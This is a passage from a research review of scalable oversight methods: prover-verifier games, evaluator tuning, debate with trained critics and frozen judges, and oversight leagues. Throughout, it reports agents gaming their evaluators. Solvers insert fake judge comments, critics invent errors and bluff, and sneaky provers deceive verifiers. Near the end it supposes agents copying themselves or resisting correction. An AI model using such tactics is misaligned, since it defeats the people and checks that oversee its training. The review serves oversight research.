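The last row is surprising because one would expect a more capable evaluator to be safer. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they also admit that the settings may have been wrong for the smallest and largest verifiers. Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. In separate attacks, no sneaky prover defeated a verifier 1/100 the prover's size after the first round, whereas some attacks on a verifier 1/1,000 the prover's size succeeded until the fifth. These results justify testing several evaluator sizes, but not preferring a weak evaluator.

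However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, about 60% compared with 80%. One way to avoid this loss is to change the order again and finish training the agent on the task before the game begins. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when that answer was wrong.

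| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, and its sneaky counterpart took longer to deceive the verifier in the second round than in the first. However, Kim and Lee note that the ordinary game's prover could not reason before writing its proof, while the translator started from a complete solution. This difference could be another reason the ordinary game did badly. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator's proof may not show how the solver reached its answer, so this arrangement suits tasks where the developer cares more about the answer than the process.

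### When the evaluator is too strict

An evaluator can also get so far ahead of the agent that the agent stops learning. In group relative policy optimization with pass-or-fail rewards, the agent learns only from groups of solutions that contain both a pass and a fail. If each solution has a 2% chance of passing, all the solutions in a group of eight fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%. The agent learns nothing from the rewards in those groups, although the developer has paid to generate and grade every solution.

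| Share of solutions that pass | Groups of eight with no gradient from the rewards |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

The table assumes that all problems are equally hard. If the average of 2% comes from a few easy problems and many impossible ones, even more groups are wasted. The last two rows show that an evaluator that accepts almost everything wastes just as many groups.

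A low pass rate can mean that the agent solves few problems or that the evaluator is too strict. For example, a 2% pass rate could come from an agent that solves 2% of the problems, or from one that solves 20% while the evaluator accepts only one in ten of its correct solutions. The labelled sample described earlier shows which is happening. If the agent solves few problems, the developer should choose easier ones or have the agent write more solutions to each, although at a 2% pass rate it takes about 35 solutions per problem for half the problems to have one that passes. If the evaluator is too strict, it needs more examples of valid work.

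Partial credit also reduces the number of groups in which all the rewards are equal, but it can add noise. Suppose the reward is the share of eight votes in favour of a solution, as in the runs of Kenton and colleagues, and all eight solutions in a group are wrong. If one solution receives a stray vote and the rest receive none, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a weight of about +2.65. It would get the same weight if it had won all eight votes. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, it is safer to skip the group or leave out the division.

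An evaluator can also become stricter through its own training. Hammond and Adam-Day trained language models as verifiers of computer programs, and after each round kept only the examples in which the verifier's verdict was right. Some verifiers that accepted few programs at first came to accept even fewer. An example with 50 correct and 50 faulty programs shows why. If a verifier accepts 10 of the correct programs and rejects 45 of the faulty ones, 82% of its 55 right verdicts are rejections, so the next round teaches it that most programs are faulty.

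To fix this, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some examples, and did so less often as training went on. Acceptance rates recovered, and there were fewer programs that the verifiers always misjudged. Average accuracy rose for some methods of interaction and fell for others.

Rare successes can have the same effect. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept training a critic while an agent improved a machine-learning program. The critic predicted whether each proposed change would help. As the program got better, helpful changes probably became rarer, and Bai, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the critic could then raise its accuracy by predicting failure more often. Such a critic would be right nearly every time but of little use for choosing the next change. Controlling the mix of successes and failures in the critic's training data would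 help here too.

### How much to spend on each verdict

More compute per verdict can make an evaluator more accurate, but it leaves less for everything else. The main experiment in *Verify Less, Evolve More* shows how a developer can divide it. The agent proposes changes to machine-learning programs, and the only sure test of a proposal is to train and evaluate the changed program, which is expensive. Bai and colleagues therefore let a frozen critic decide the easy cases:

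1. The critic judges each proposal 16 times, and each judgment is a vote for "improves", "no change" or "worse".
2. If at most three votes disagree with the majority, the majority verdict determines the reward.
3. If more votes disagree, the program runs the real test.

Only 36.3% of the proposals needed the real test, so 10,000 tests were enough for about 110 updates of the agent, compared with about 40 when every proposal was tested. On a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, the agent with 9 billion parameters scored 25.21 when trained this way and 19.57 when every proposal was tested. For the agent with 35 billion parameters, the scores were 24.55 and 19.29.

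Using more than 16 votes helped little more, and votes can agree on a wrong answer. On held-out examples, the rule sent about 30% of the proposals to the real test and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. If the critic were wrong on a third of all proposals, roughly one in seven of the rewards it decided without the real test would be wrong.

In a longer run, the agent could learn to make proposals that the critic is confidently wrong about, and the rule would never send those to the real test. Testing a small random share of the confident cases would reveal this. The results could also be used to update the critic, which stayed frozen in this experiment.

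Bai and colleagues point out that they counted real tests and not total compute, so the 16 votes are an additional cost. Let v be the cost of one vote and C the cost of a real test. Testing everything costs C per proposal, while voting first costs 16v + 0.363C. Voting first is cheaper only if

C > 16v / 0.637 ≈ 25v

Training a machine-learning model easily takes more compute than 25 votes, but running a short program to check an answer does not, so the developer should run the program every time when one can check the answer.

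In older online discussions of AI oversight, people considered an evaluator that takes ten times as much compute to run as the agent. Grading every attempt would then make training take eleven times as much compute as the attempts alone. To use less compute on verdicts than on attempts, the developer would have to grade fewer than one attempt in ten and find a way for the agent to learn from the rest. Supporters of the idea replied that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. Sceptics doubted that an agent with so few verdicts could compete with one trained on a reward that takes little compute. The results of Bai and colleagues support a compromise in which an evaluator that needs little compute grades most attempts and one that needs more grades those where the first is unsure, but only if the first is reasonably accurate.

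The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* applies the same reasoning to human labels. It argues that people could judge most actions of an AI system if they had enough time, so the practical constraint is the time available for each action. For example, 1,000 hours of expert time could produce 60,000 one-minute labels or 1,000 one-hour labels. If more capable agents learn more from each label, the one-hour labels may become the better choice, because longer checks can catch subtler errors. The best way to spend an evaluator's budget therefore depends partly on how quickly agents learn from labels, which is unknown.

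The post also distinguishes between having too few labels and getting them too late. If a check takes two days and the agent is updated every hour, the verdict applies to a version of the agent that is 48 updates old. The developer has to speed up the check or update the agent less often, because buying more labels doesn't shorten the delay.

### Matching the adjustment to the symptom

The table below lists the adjustments that follow from these results. They are rules of thumb, since nobody has compared them all in the same training run. Debate, where a critic also learns, adds settings such as separate learning rates and word limits.

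| Symptom | Likely imbalance | Adjustment to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while accuracy on labelled samples falls | The agent learns faster than the evaluator | Pause the agent, train the evaluator on recent outputs, then resume with smaller steps |
| Outputs swing between two extremes, or old exploits return | Each side overreacts to the other's latest change | Update in turn, limit extreme scores, and mix older outputs into the evaluator's data |
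| The evaluator does well on current outputs, but a spare agent soon defeats a frozen copy | The evaluator has only met weak opponents | Train the agent for longer between evaluator updates, or train a sneaky agent to supply harder examples |
| Nearly everything fails, including work that is right | The evaluator is too strict | Add valid examples to its training and check its balance of acceptances and rejections |
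| Nearly everything fails, and the work is wrong | The problems are too hard for the agent | Use easier problems or larger groups |
| Nearly everything passes | The evaluator is too lenient, or the problems are too easy | Label a sample, then retrain the evaluator or use harder problems |
| Repeated verdicts on the same output disagree | The evaluator has too little compute for each verdict | Add votes until the gains level off, and send the remaining disagreements to a stronger check |
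| Verdicts arrive after the agent has changed | The evaluator is too slow | Use a faster first check, or update the agent less often |

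## Training debaters before a frozen judge

In debate, the developer freezes the judge and trains a critic, often as capable as the agent, to point out errors in the agent's work. The critic may get better at exposing convincing errors as the agent gets better at writing them. But both can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### The argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to win debates against each other. The agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test for each kind of task.

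In one of their examples, a debate settles a question that the judge could not answer alone. An agent claims to have counted the primes among the first 2²⁰ whole numbers, about a million. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and the opponent picks out a wrong half. The agent then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test, but the method needs an opponent that knows where the error is.

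Irving and colleagues describe the general pattern with a fixed procedure H, which stands for the judge and answers yes or no to a question q:

judge alone: H(q)

judge and one agent: ∃x H(q, x)

judge, agent and critic: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In the last line, the question is whether there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever objection y the critic raises. Longer debates add more terms. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

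Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges do not follow a fixed procedure. In their one experiment, the debaters chose which six pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. These debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not change them, whereas debaters who write sentences can also make things up.

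### Rewards that add up to one

Kenton and colleagues use the short form of the game, which gives the solver a reward of r and the critic 1 − r. Subtracting ½ from each reward would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs in the same way, with one player receiving the probability that the judge accepts and the other the probability that it does not. If a type of question has a sound debate procedure, the player arguing for a true answer has a strategy that earns at least a fixed amount against any opponent.

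The two rewards always add up to 1, so the debaters cannot both gain by cooperating, whereas the two copies in Luo and colleagues' game could. A critic that lets a bad solution pass loses exactly what the solver gains. This removes the incentive to collude, but Kenton and colleagues note that models that were already badly misaligned could still conspire to fool the judge.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first response from the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue one side as strongly as possible. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions.

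### How the debaters trained

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the two debaters, a solver and a critic, came from one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the held-out competition problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The solver and the critic reasoned in private, and the judge saw only the finished solution and critique. As in the runs without a critic, the judge's eight votes on the final answer set the reward. Overlong critiques and faulty formatting reduced the reward.

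For each problem, the program randomly picks one of two turns, the solution or the critique. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions and a critique of each. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. The update uses only the chosen turn, so about half of each batch trains the solver and half the critic. Each critique used for training is compared with others of the same solution, so none does well merely because that solution was easy to criticize.

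Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

The table shows the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| True labels | 77.30% |

The critic added 2.11 percentage points, and true labels added 4.67, so the share of the gap that debate recovered is

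(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than the gain because it relies on only one run with true labels, compared with three runs without a critic and four with one. If another run with true labels had peaked one point higher or lower, the percentage would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Picking the best moment of each run may also favour debate slightly, since a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances of a lucky reading.

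The difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy and the judge's MCC kept falling, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Debate may therefore do less damage than training without a critic if a developer who has no labels trains for too long.

The transcripts show that, without a critic, the solver learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Solvers trained with a critic did not develop this habit, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

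The lower learning rate complicates the comparison, because an agent that changes more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A run without a critic at the same low rate would show how much of the stability came from slower learning. But slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers with slightly older and newer critics and found that the critic stopped making clear progress after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%. The judge was still reliable after that. They saw no sign of cycling, but they paired versions only 5% of training apart, so the test could have missed slower cycles.

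### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with only a critic. The reply did not help the normal judge.

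The weakened judge's MCC was lower from the start, but with the rebuttal it fell no faster than the normal judge's with a critic alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. That would make sense if many of the judge's early errors were random, since random errors slow learning without pushing it in a wrong direction.

The debaters argued poorly. The critic bluffed, invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations and capital letters. But the judge focused more on the mathematics after this exchange than it did with less debate, so the extra turn helped.

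### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the solver was prompted to give a wrong final answer. At first it did, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its solution. But correct solutions won more votes, so it soon learned to ignore the instruction. Its accuracy eventually reached about the usual peak with or without a critic, and the judge again stayed more reliable with a critic.

In some runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also prompted the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The critic invented errors throughout training because the judge kept believing them. This lowered the judge's MCC, but the solver still reached about the same accuracy. They call this a fairly mild test. A prompt is easy to override, and the result is only weak evidence about a model that has learned during earlier training to hide its bad behaviour.

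### The word limit

Debate did not work in the first experiments. The critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. To restore the balance, Kenton and colleagues limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic in proportion to the excess. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. The limit applied only to the critique, so the critic could still reason privately at any length to search for errors.

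A tight limit also makes some true objections harder to explain. A critic may need only one sentence to point out a wrong sum, but several paragraphs to show that a plausible lemma fails in an unusual case. If the judge can't follow the short version, the solver isn't penalized for the error. This probably happens most with subtle errors, which are the ones a weak judge most needs help to catch.

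The limit also blocks only one way of misleading the judge. When limited to 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language, and it still occasionally dominated. It also learned to complain about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

Asking the critic to be honest did not help. In most runs, its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received almost no reward for confirming that a solution was correct, so by the end it rarely did so. Critics prompted to argue against the solution learned the same behaviour.

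### Finding an error and proving it to the judge

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early, which could mean it had reached the limit of its ability to find errors. To check this, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained two critics using true labels. One earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and the other for arguments that led the judge to the correct verdict.

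The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, so the model could recognise many errors. The second improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge seldom changed its vote.

An invented example shows how much noise in the votes could matter. Suppose a wrong solution has a 60% chance of getting each vote after a poor critique and a 50% chance after a good one. With eight votes per critique, the wrong solution gets fewer votes after the good critique in only 56% of comparisons. In the other 44%, either the votes tie and the pair provides no training signal, or training favours the poor critique. Sixteen or more votes would help, but only if the judge responds to good arguments at all.

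The task was also hard to argue about, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic showed that a step was wrong, the answer could still be right by luck, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Proofs graded for their reasoning would suit debate better, because one fatal flaw would be enough to reject the proof.

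The second critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, whereas the critic in a normal debate only attacks. The second critic's slow progress therefore does not prove that ordinary critics are equally bad at exposing errors, but it suggests that a judge can fail to use much of the information a critic has.

### Critics that beat correct solutions

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of another team, which trained debaters at about the same time and saw the critic exploit the judge. That team used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for both debaters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Its debaters argued over problems from MATH, an older and easier collection.

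The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution was right, then condemned it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

Surprisingly, the solver kept improving. This is possible because the training algorithm compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose (with invented figures) that harsh critiques cut the judge's acceptance of right solutions from 80% to 20%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 5%. Right solutions still get a higher reward on average, so the updates still reinforce them. The judge's verdicts can therefore still train the solver, even though they have become nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is right.

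The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results, most obviously in the length of the critiques. The other team allowed up to 768 tokens, which is several hundred words, and Kenton and colleagues also saw the critic dominate when they set no tight limit. The starting model could already solve most of the easier problems, so there were fewer real errors to find and a critic more often had to mislead the judge to win. The results also came from a single run of each version, so chance may have played a part.

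### When a judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looks more closely at the judge, without training any of the models. The agent wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the result, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison, called consultancy, the agent argued for its own solution with no critic.

The results are macro-F1 scores, each the average of an F1 score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. The F1 score for wrong solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects and the share of rejected solutions that are wrong. The score for right solutions is calculated the same way from the solutions it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores badly because it rejects no wrong solutions.

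| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Correct verdicts the judge had checked itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% and 31% |
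| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% and 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but in the last two it was only about as good. The critic's advantage over the judge, called the critic-judge gap, predicted the gains better than a more familiar measure, the gap between how well the stronger model checks solutions and how well it writes them. The stronger model was better at checking than at writing in all five pairs, but that doesn't help a judge that can already check just as well.

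The judge also has to test what the critic claims. Once they had a critique to read, the judges in the last two pairs often stopped doing their own checks and just summarised what the debaters had said. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so an experiment with only five pairs cannot separate these two conditions from general ability. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

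Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of right solutions the judge rejected. This is useful for training because wrongly accepted solutions teach the agent bad habits. Rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

A developer can measure both conditions on a labelled sample before training starts. The critic should classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge's written reasons should show that it tested the critic's claims. Passing this check does not guarantee that debate will keep working, because these critics had never trained against the judge. Training might increase the critic's advantage over the judge by making it better at finding errors, or it might teach the critic to discourage the judge from checking.

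### Does the critic need training?

Debate would be cheaper if a developer could use a fixed critic and train only the agent. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this idea in 2026 with best-of-n selection instead of reinforcement learning. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge gave every pair a score J(a, c), the probability that solution a is right after critique c. A perfectly optimised solver facing a perfectly optimised critic would choose the solution with the highest value of

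min over c of J(a, c)

which is the score that the solution keeps after the most damaging critique. By varying how many solutions and critiques the selection could choose from, Arcadia Alignment could strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

Selecting programs by the judge's score alone made the chosen programs worse, as overoptimization would predict. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no clear difference to average accuracy in any of the three areas. Adding a reply from the solver helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

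One published example suggests why a stronger critic may not help much. A program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. A weak critique checked several small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique used a network with one central point connected to two others, where the true average is 4 but the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

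But the true average is 5. Starting from the centre, the walk takes one step to the first outer point and one step back. Each attempt to reach the other outer point then has an even chance of success, so on average one attempt fails, which takes two steps, before a final step reaches it. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5. The critique was right that the program was wrong, but the number it relied on was also wrong. Selecting for the judge's reaction rewards a confident calculation whether or not it is correct.

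Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary experiments that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They therefore consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver. The two studies' designs differ enough that both results could be right.

| Study | How the solver improved | What the critic could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
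| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Attack in at most 150 words | Training the critic was necessary |
| The team with Qwen and Llama models | Reinforcement learning | Attack at length, with the last word | The solver improved, but the critic misled the judge |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No training | Agree or disagree | An untrained critic helped three of five judges |
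| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among existing solutions | Attack in one to three paragraphs | An untrained critic gave nearly all the benefit |

The most important difference between selection and reinforcement learning is probably how strongly they optimise. Selection can only pick from solutions that the model already writes, separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and carry it over to every other question. In a further experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which used a fifth of the training data, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. Over a long training run, a solver could learn what a fixed critic overlooks, just as it learns the errors of a frozen evaluator, but a critic that keeps learning has a chance to respond.

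Arcadia Alignment's test was also less realistic in other ways. To save money, the group had its debaters write without reasoning first, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one. The main judge answered with a single word, although a judge that could reason first gave similar results on the programming questions. The group acknowledges that with so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

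The most useful next experiment would compare solvers trained by reinforcement learning against three kinds of critic: one that stays frozen, one that trains throughout, and a frozen one that the developer periodically replaces with a newer copy. If periodic replacement worked as well as continuous training, developers could avoid most of the difficulty of training two debaters at once.

### A judge trained before the debaters

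In some earlier work on debate, researchers trained the judge before the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts about earlier debates and one-sided arguments. Before fine-tuning, the judge agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time, although only half of those debaters were defending the right answer. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and its stated confidence more reliable.

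The debaters were trained from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One defended the right answer to a question about a short story and the other defended a wrong one, while the judge could read only the passages they quoted. After the debaters were trained to win, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. Training debaters to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. According to Arnesen and colleagues, an earlier attempt to train debaters, in Anthropic (2023), had not produced a significant increase in the judge's accuracy.

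The gain came partly from information the judge couldn't see, because better debaters could choose better quotations. In the mathematics experiments, the judge could already see everything it needed. Arnesen and colleagues measured how well the judge chose between answers assigned to the debaters, so their result does not show that debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

Much of the benefit may not require debaters to answer each other. The judge was almost as accurate when it read one-sided arguments for both answers together, without replies, as it was with debate. However, its accuracy did not improve as the debaters making these one-sided arguments became more persuasive.

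This setup combines two arrangements, because the judge first trains on an evaluator-only signal and is then frozen. The same order might help with long critiques. A developer could train the judge on debates with known answers, including many in which a long and emphatic critique is wrong, and then freeze it. If the critic could write 500 words without swaying the judge by length and emphasis alone, it would have room to explain subtle errors that a 150-word limit may force it to leave out.

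## Whether the evaluator's lead can last as the agent becomes more capable

If a developer trains a judge before the debaters and then freezes it, the judge starts with an advantage, but the debaters keep learning. Every other way of favouring the evaluator, such as giving it extra labels, tools or practice, may likewise put it ahead of today's agent without keeping it ahead as the agent becomes more capable.

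### The argument for oversight leagues

The most explicit argument for favouring the evaluator is in a 2022 online post proposing oversight leagues. In such a league, the agent and the evaluator learn mainly by trying to outdo each other, and the evaluator gets extra training to keep it slightly ahead. The idea draws on AlphaStar, a program that learned the computer game StarCraft II by playing against a league of current and past opponents.

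| Training signal | Who learns from it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The current opponent | Both | The agent looks for the evaluator's latest weaknesses, and the evaluator learns to spot the agent's latest tricks |
| Past opponents | Both | Each side also trains against earlier versions of the other, so that it does not forget old weaknesses or tricks |
| Simulated future opponents | The evaluator | The program simulates several future updates of both sides and avoids changes to the evaluator that the agent could easily counter |
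| Small adversarial changes | The evaluator | The program finds tiny changes to an input that cause the largest errors, then trains the evaluator on them |
| "Contrastive dreaming" | The evaluator | The program alters an input freely until the evaluator's score is as high as possible, then uses the result as an example of bad work |

Contrastive dreaming assumes that the highest-scoring results are bad. The proposal compares them to images altered to maximize a classifier's "dog" score, which look nothing like real dogs. But if the evaluator is already good, some of the highest-scoring results may be good work, and labelling them as bad would make the evaluator worse.

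The case for the scheme rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it adds to the argument |
|---|---|
| Nobody is likely to write down human values exactly before very powerful AI arrives | The evaluator will be an imperfect model with errors to exploit |
| Capability lies on a single scale, and an agent far enough up the scale can exploit any fixed evaluator | The evaluator must keep learning, at least as fast as the agent |
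| People cannot become better evaluators at an unlimited rate | The evaluator must be an automated system |
| An agent can learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead, but only within a small range | The two can improve together if the lead stays small |
| Even a small lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use it to gain a lasting advantage | The evaluator needs a safety margin at all times, so it needs signals of its own |

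Some simple arithmetic shows how the assumptions fit together. Suppose the evaluator starts L points ahead on the single scale. Each week the agent gains a points, and the evaluator gains e points from training against the agent and u points from signals of its own. After t weeks, the evaluator's lead is

L + (e + u − a) · t

In an example with invented numbers, the evaluator starts L = 10 points ahead and the agent gains a = 3 points a week. A frozen evaluator loses its lead in just over three weeks. If the evaluator learns from the agent and gains 2 points a week, its lead lasts ten weeks. If it also gains 1 point a week from its own signals, the lead stays at 10 indefinitely. If it gains 2 points a week from those signals instead, the lead grows until the evaluator is too far ahead for the agent to learn from it.

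### Exact rules and human graders

According to the proposal, an oversight league would be unnecessary if human values could be stated exactly or if people could keep up as evaluators. Narrow tasks often do have an exact rule. For example, a program can check a formal proof completely, and even a more capable agent cannot exploit the program unless it has a bug. The league is meant for tasks that have no such rule and that people cannot keep up with as evaluators.

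It is unclear whether people could keep up with a more capable agent, but AI systems can help them. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many subtle bugs, but if a second model points out possible bugs, checking each one is much easier than finding it.

There is little evidence on how effective such help is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no research on how people could supervise AI systems that produce code and experiments in bulk. It also finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

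### One scale or many

A commenter on the proposal gave a counterexample to the single scale. An agent might be able to exploit a very strong evaluator but not a very weak one, if the weak one has a rule to reject everything from an agent with exactly that agent's source code. Almost any other agent could exploit the weak evaluator, so no single ranking can predict which agents can exploit which evaluators.

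The author agreed that this was probably the most fragile assumption, but doubted that the proposed training would produce such an evaluator. The example is artificial, but there are more practical ones. A simple program that checks a sum is far less capable than a language model, yet no argument can make it accept a wrong sum. The proposal also mentions that an evaluator might be better than the agent at some things and worse at others.

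If ability doesn't fall on a single scale, a developer can sometimes keep an evaluator effective without giving up much, because the evaluator only needs to be better than the agent at detecting the errors that matter. But high average ability then doesn't guarantee safety. If the evaluator is excellent at algebra and poor at geometry, an agent that trains on its verdicts may learn to put its errors in the geometry.

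Some evidence suggests that a more capable evaluator is harder to exploit. When Reddy M and Karmakar used a language model's scores to select among programs, a weak judge lost a significant part of its effectiveness as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, while a stronger judge showed no significant loss. The test used at most 48 candidates per problem, so it does not show how much selection pressure the stronger judge could withstand.

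### How large the lead can be

The claim that the lead must stay small applies poorly to an evaluator that judges work on its merits. It comes mainly from experience with GANs, in which the generator may learn little from a discriminator that is far ahead. In the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the agent reached its highest accuracy when it trained on true labels, which are the verdicts a perfect evaluator would give.

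An evaluator that is too strict or problems that are too hard can stop the agent from learning, but making the evaluator more accurate doesn't necessarily cause either. A developer therefore doesn't need to limit the evaluator's accuracy to help the agent learn, but may need to choose easier problems.

### Regaining a lost lead

The most important assumption for the design is that the evaluator can't regain a lost lead. If so, a developer must never let the evaluator fall behind, even briefly. Otherwise, the developer can let the agent get ahead, find out how it did so, and retrain the evaluator.

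Kirchner and colleagues deliberately let the sneaky prover learn to deceive the verifier before each retraining. Temporarily losing the lead helped the verifier become harder to deceive.

Further experiments by Reddy M and Karmakar test recovery more directly. A search program tried to find short computer programs that an evaluator would score highly. At each of 250 steps, it proposed 16 changes and moved to the one the evaluator scored highest. With a frozen evaluator, the search reached a program that the evaluator overrated after about 15 steps and stayed there. The program's real score remained at 0.18.

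In another version, the researchers retrained the evaluator every 25 steps on the results of running 25 programs that the search had visited. The first retraining came later than the point where the search had exploited the frozen evaluator, yet the real score reached 0.30 and was still rising at the end. In a larger replication, the frozen evaluator overrated the search's programs by about 0.27. The updated evaluator overrated them by at most 0.04, even when the search moved to unfamiliar kinds of programs after each update.

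They also tried this with reinforcement learning. With the frozen evaluator, the agent's real score fell by 90%. When they retrained the evaluator on real results for a tenth of the data, the agent's real score was six times as high, or about 60% of the level before the fall, so retraining prevented most of the loss.

In these experiments, the agent could not affect the correct labels, hide what it was doing or prevent the retraining. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that acts in the world, where it might copy itself, alter the evaluator's data or behave well until the developer has deployed it. The proposal's author thought that extra training might help an evaluator catch up, and that a developer could return the agent to an earlier version, but recognized that the second remedy depends on the agent not resisting correction.

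For ordinary training runs, a brief loss of the lead seems acceptable if the developer can detect it and keeps the agent away from real systems in the meantime. The safety margin matters much more once the agent can cause irreversible damage.

### Many end points for the same examples

An evaluator could stay ahead of its agent forever and still reward the wrong things. In the proposal, competition is meant to push the evaluator towards human values. People supply a fixed set of good examples at the start, and the agent supplies bad examples that become subtler as it improves.

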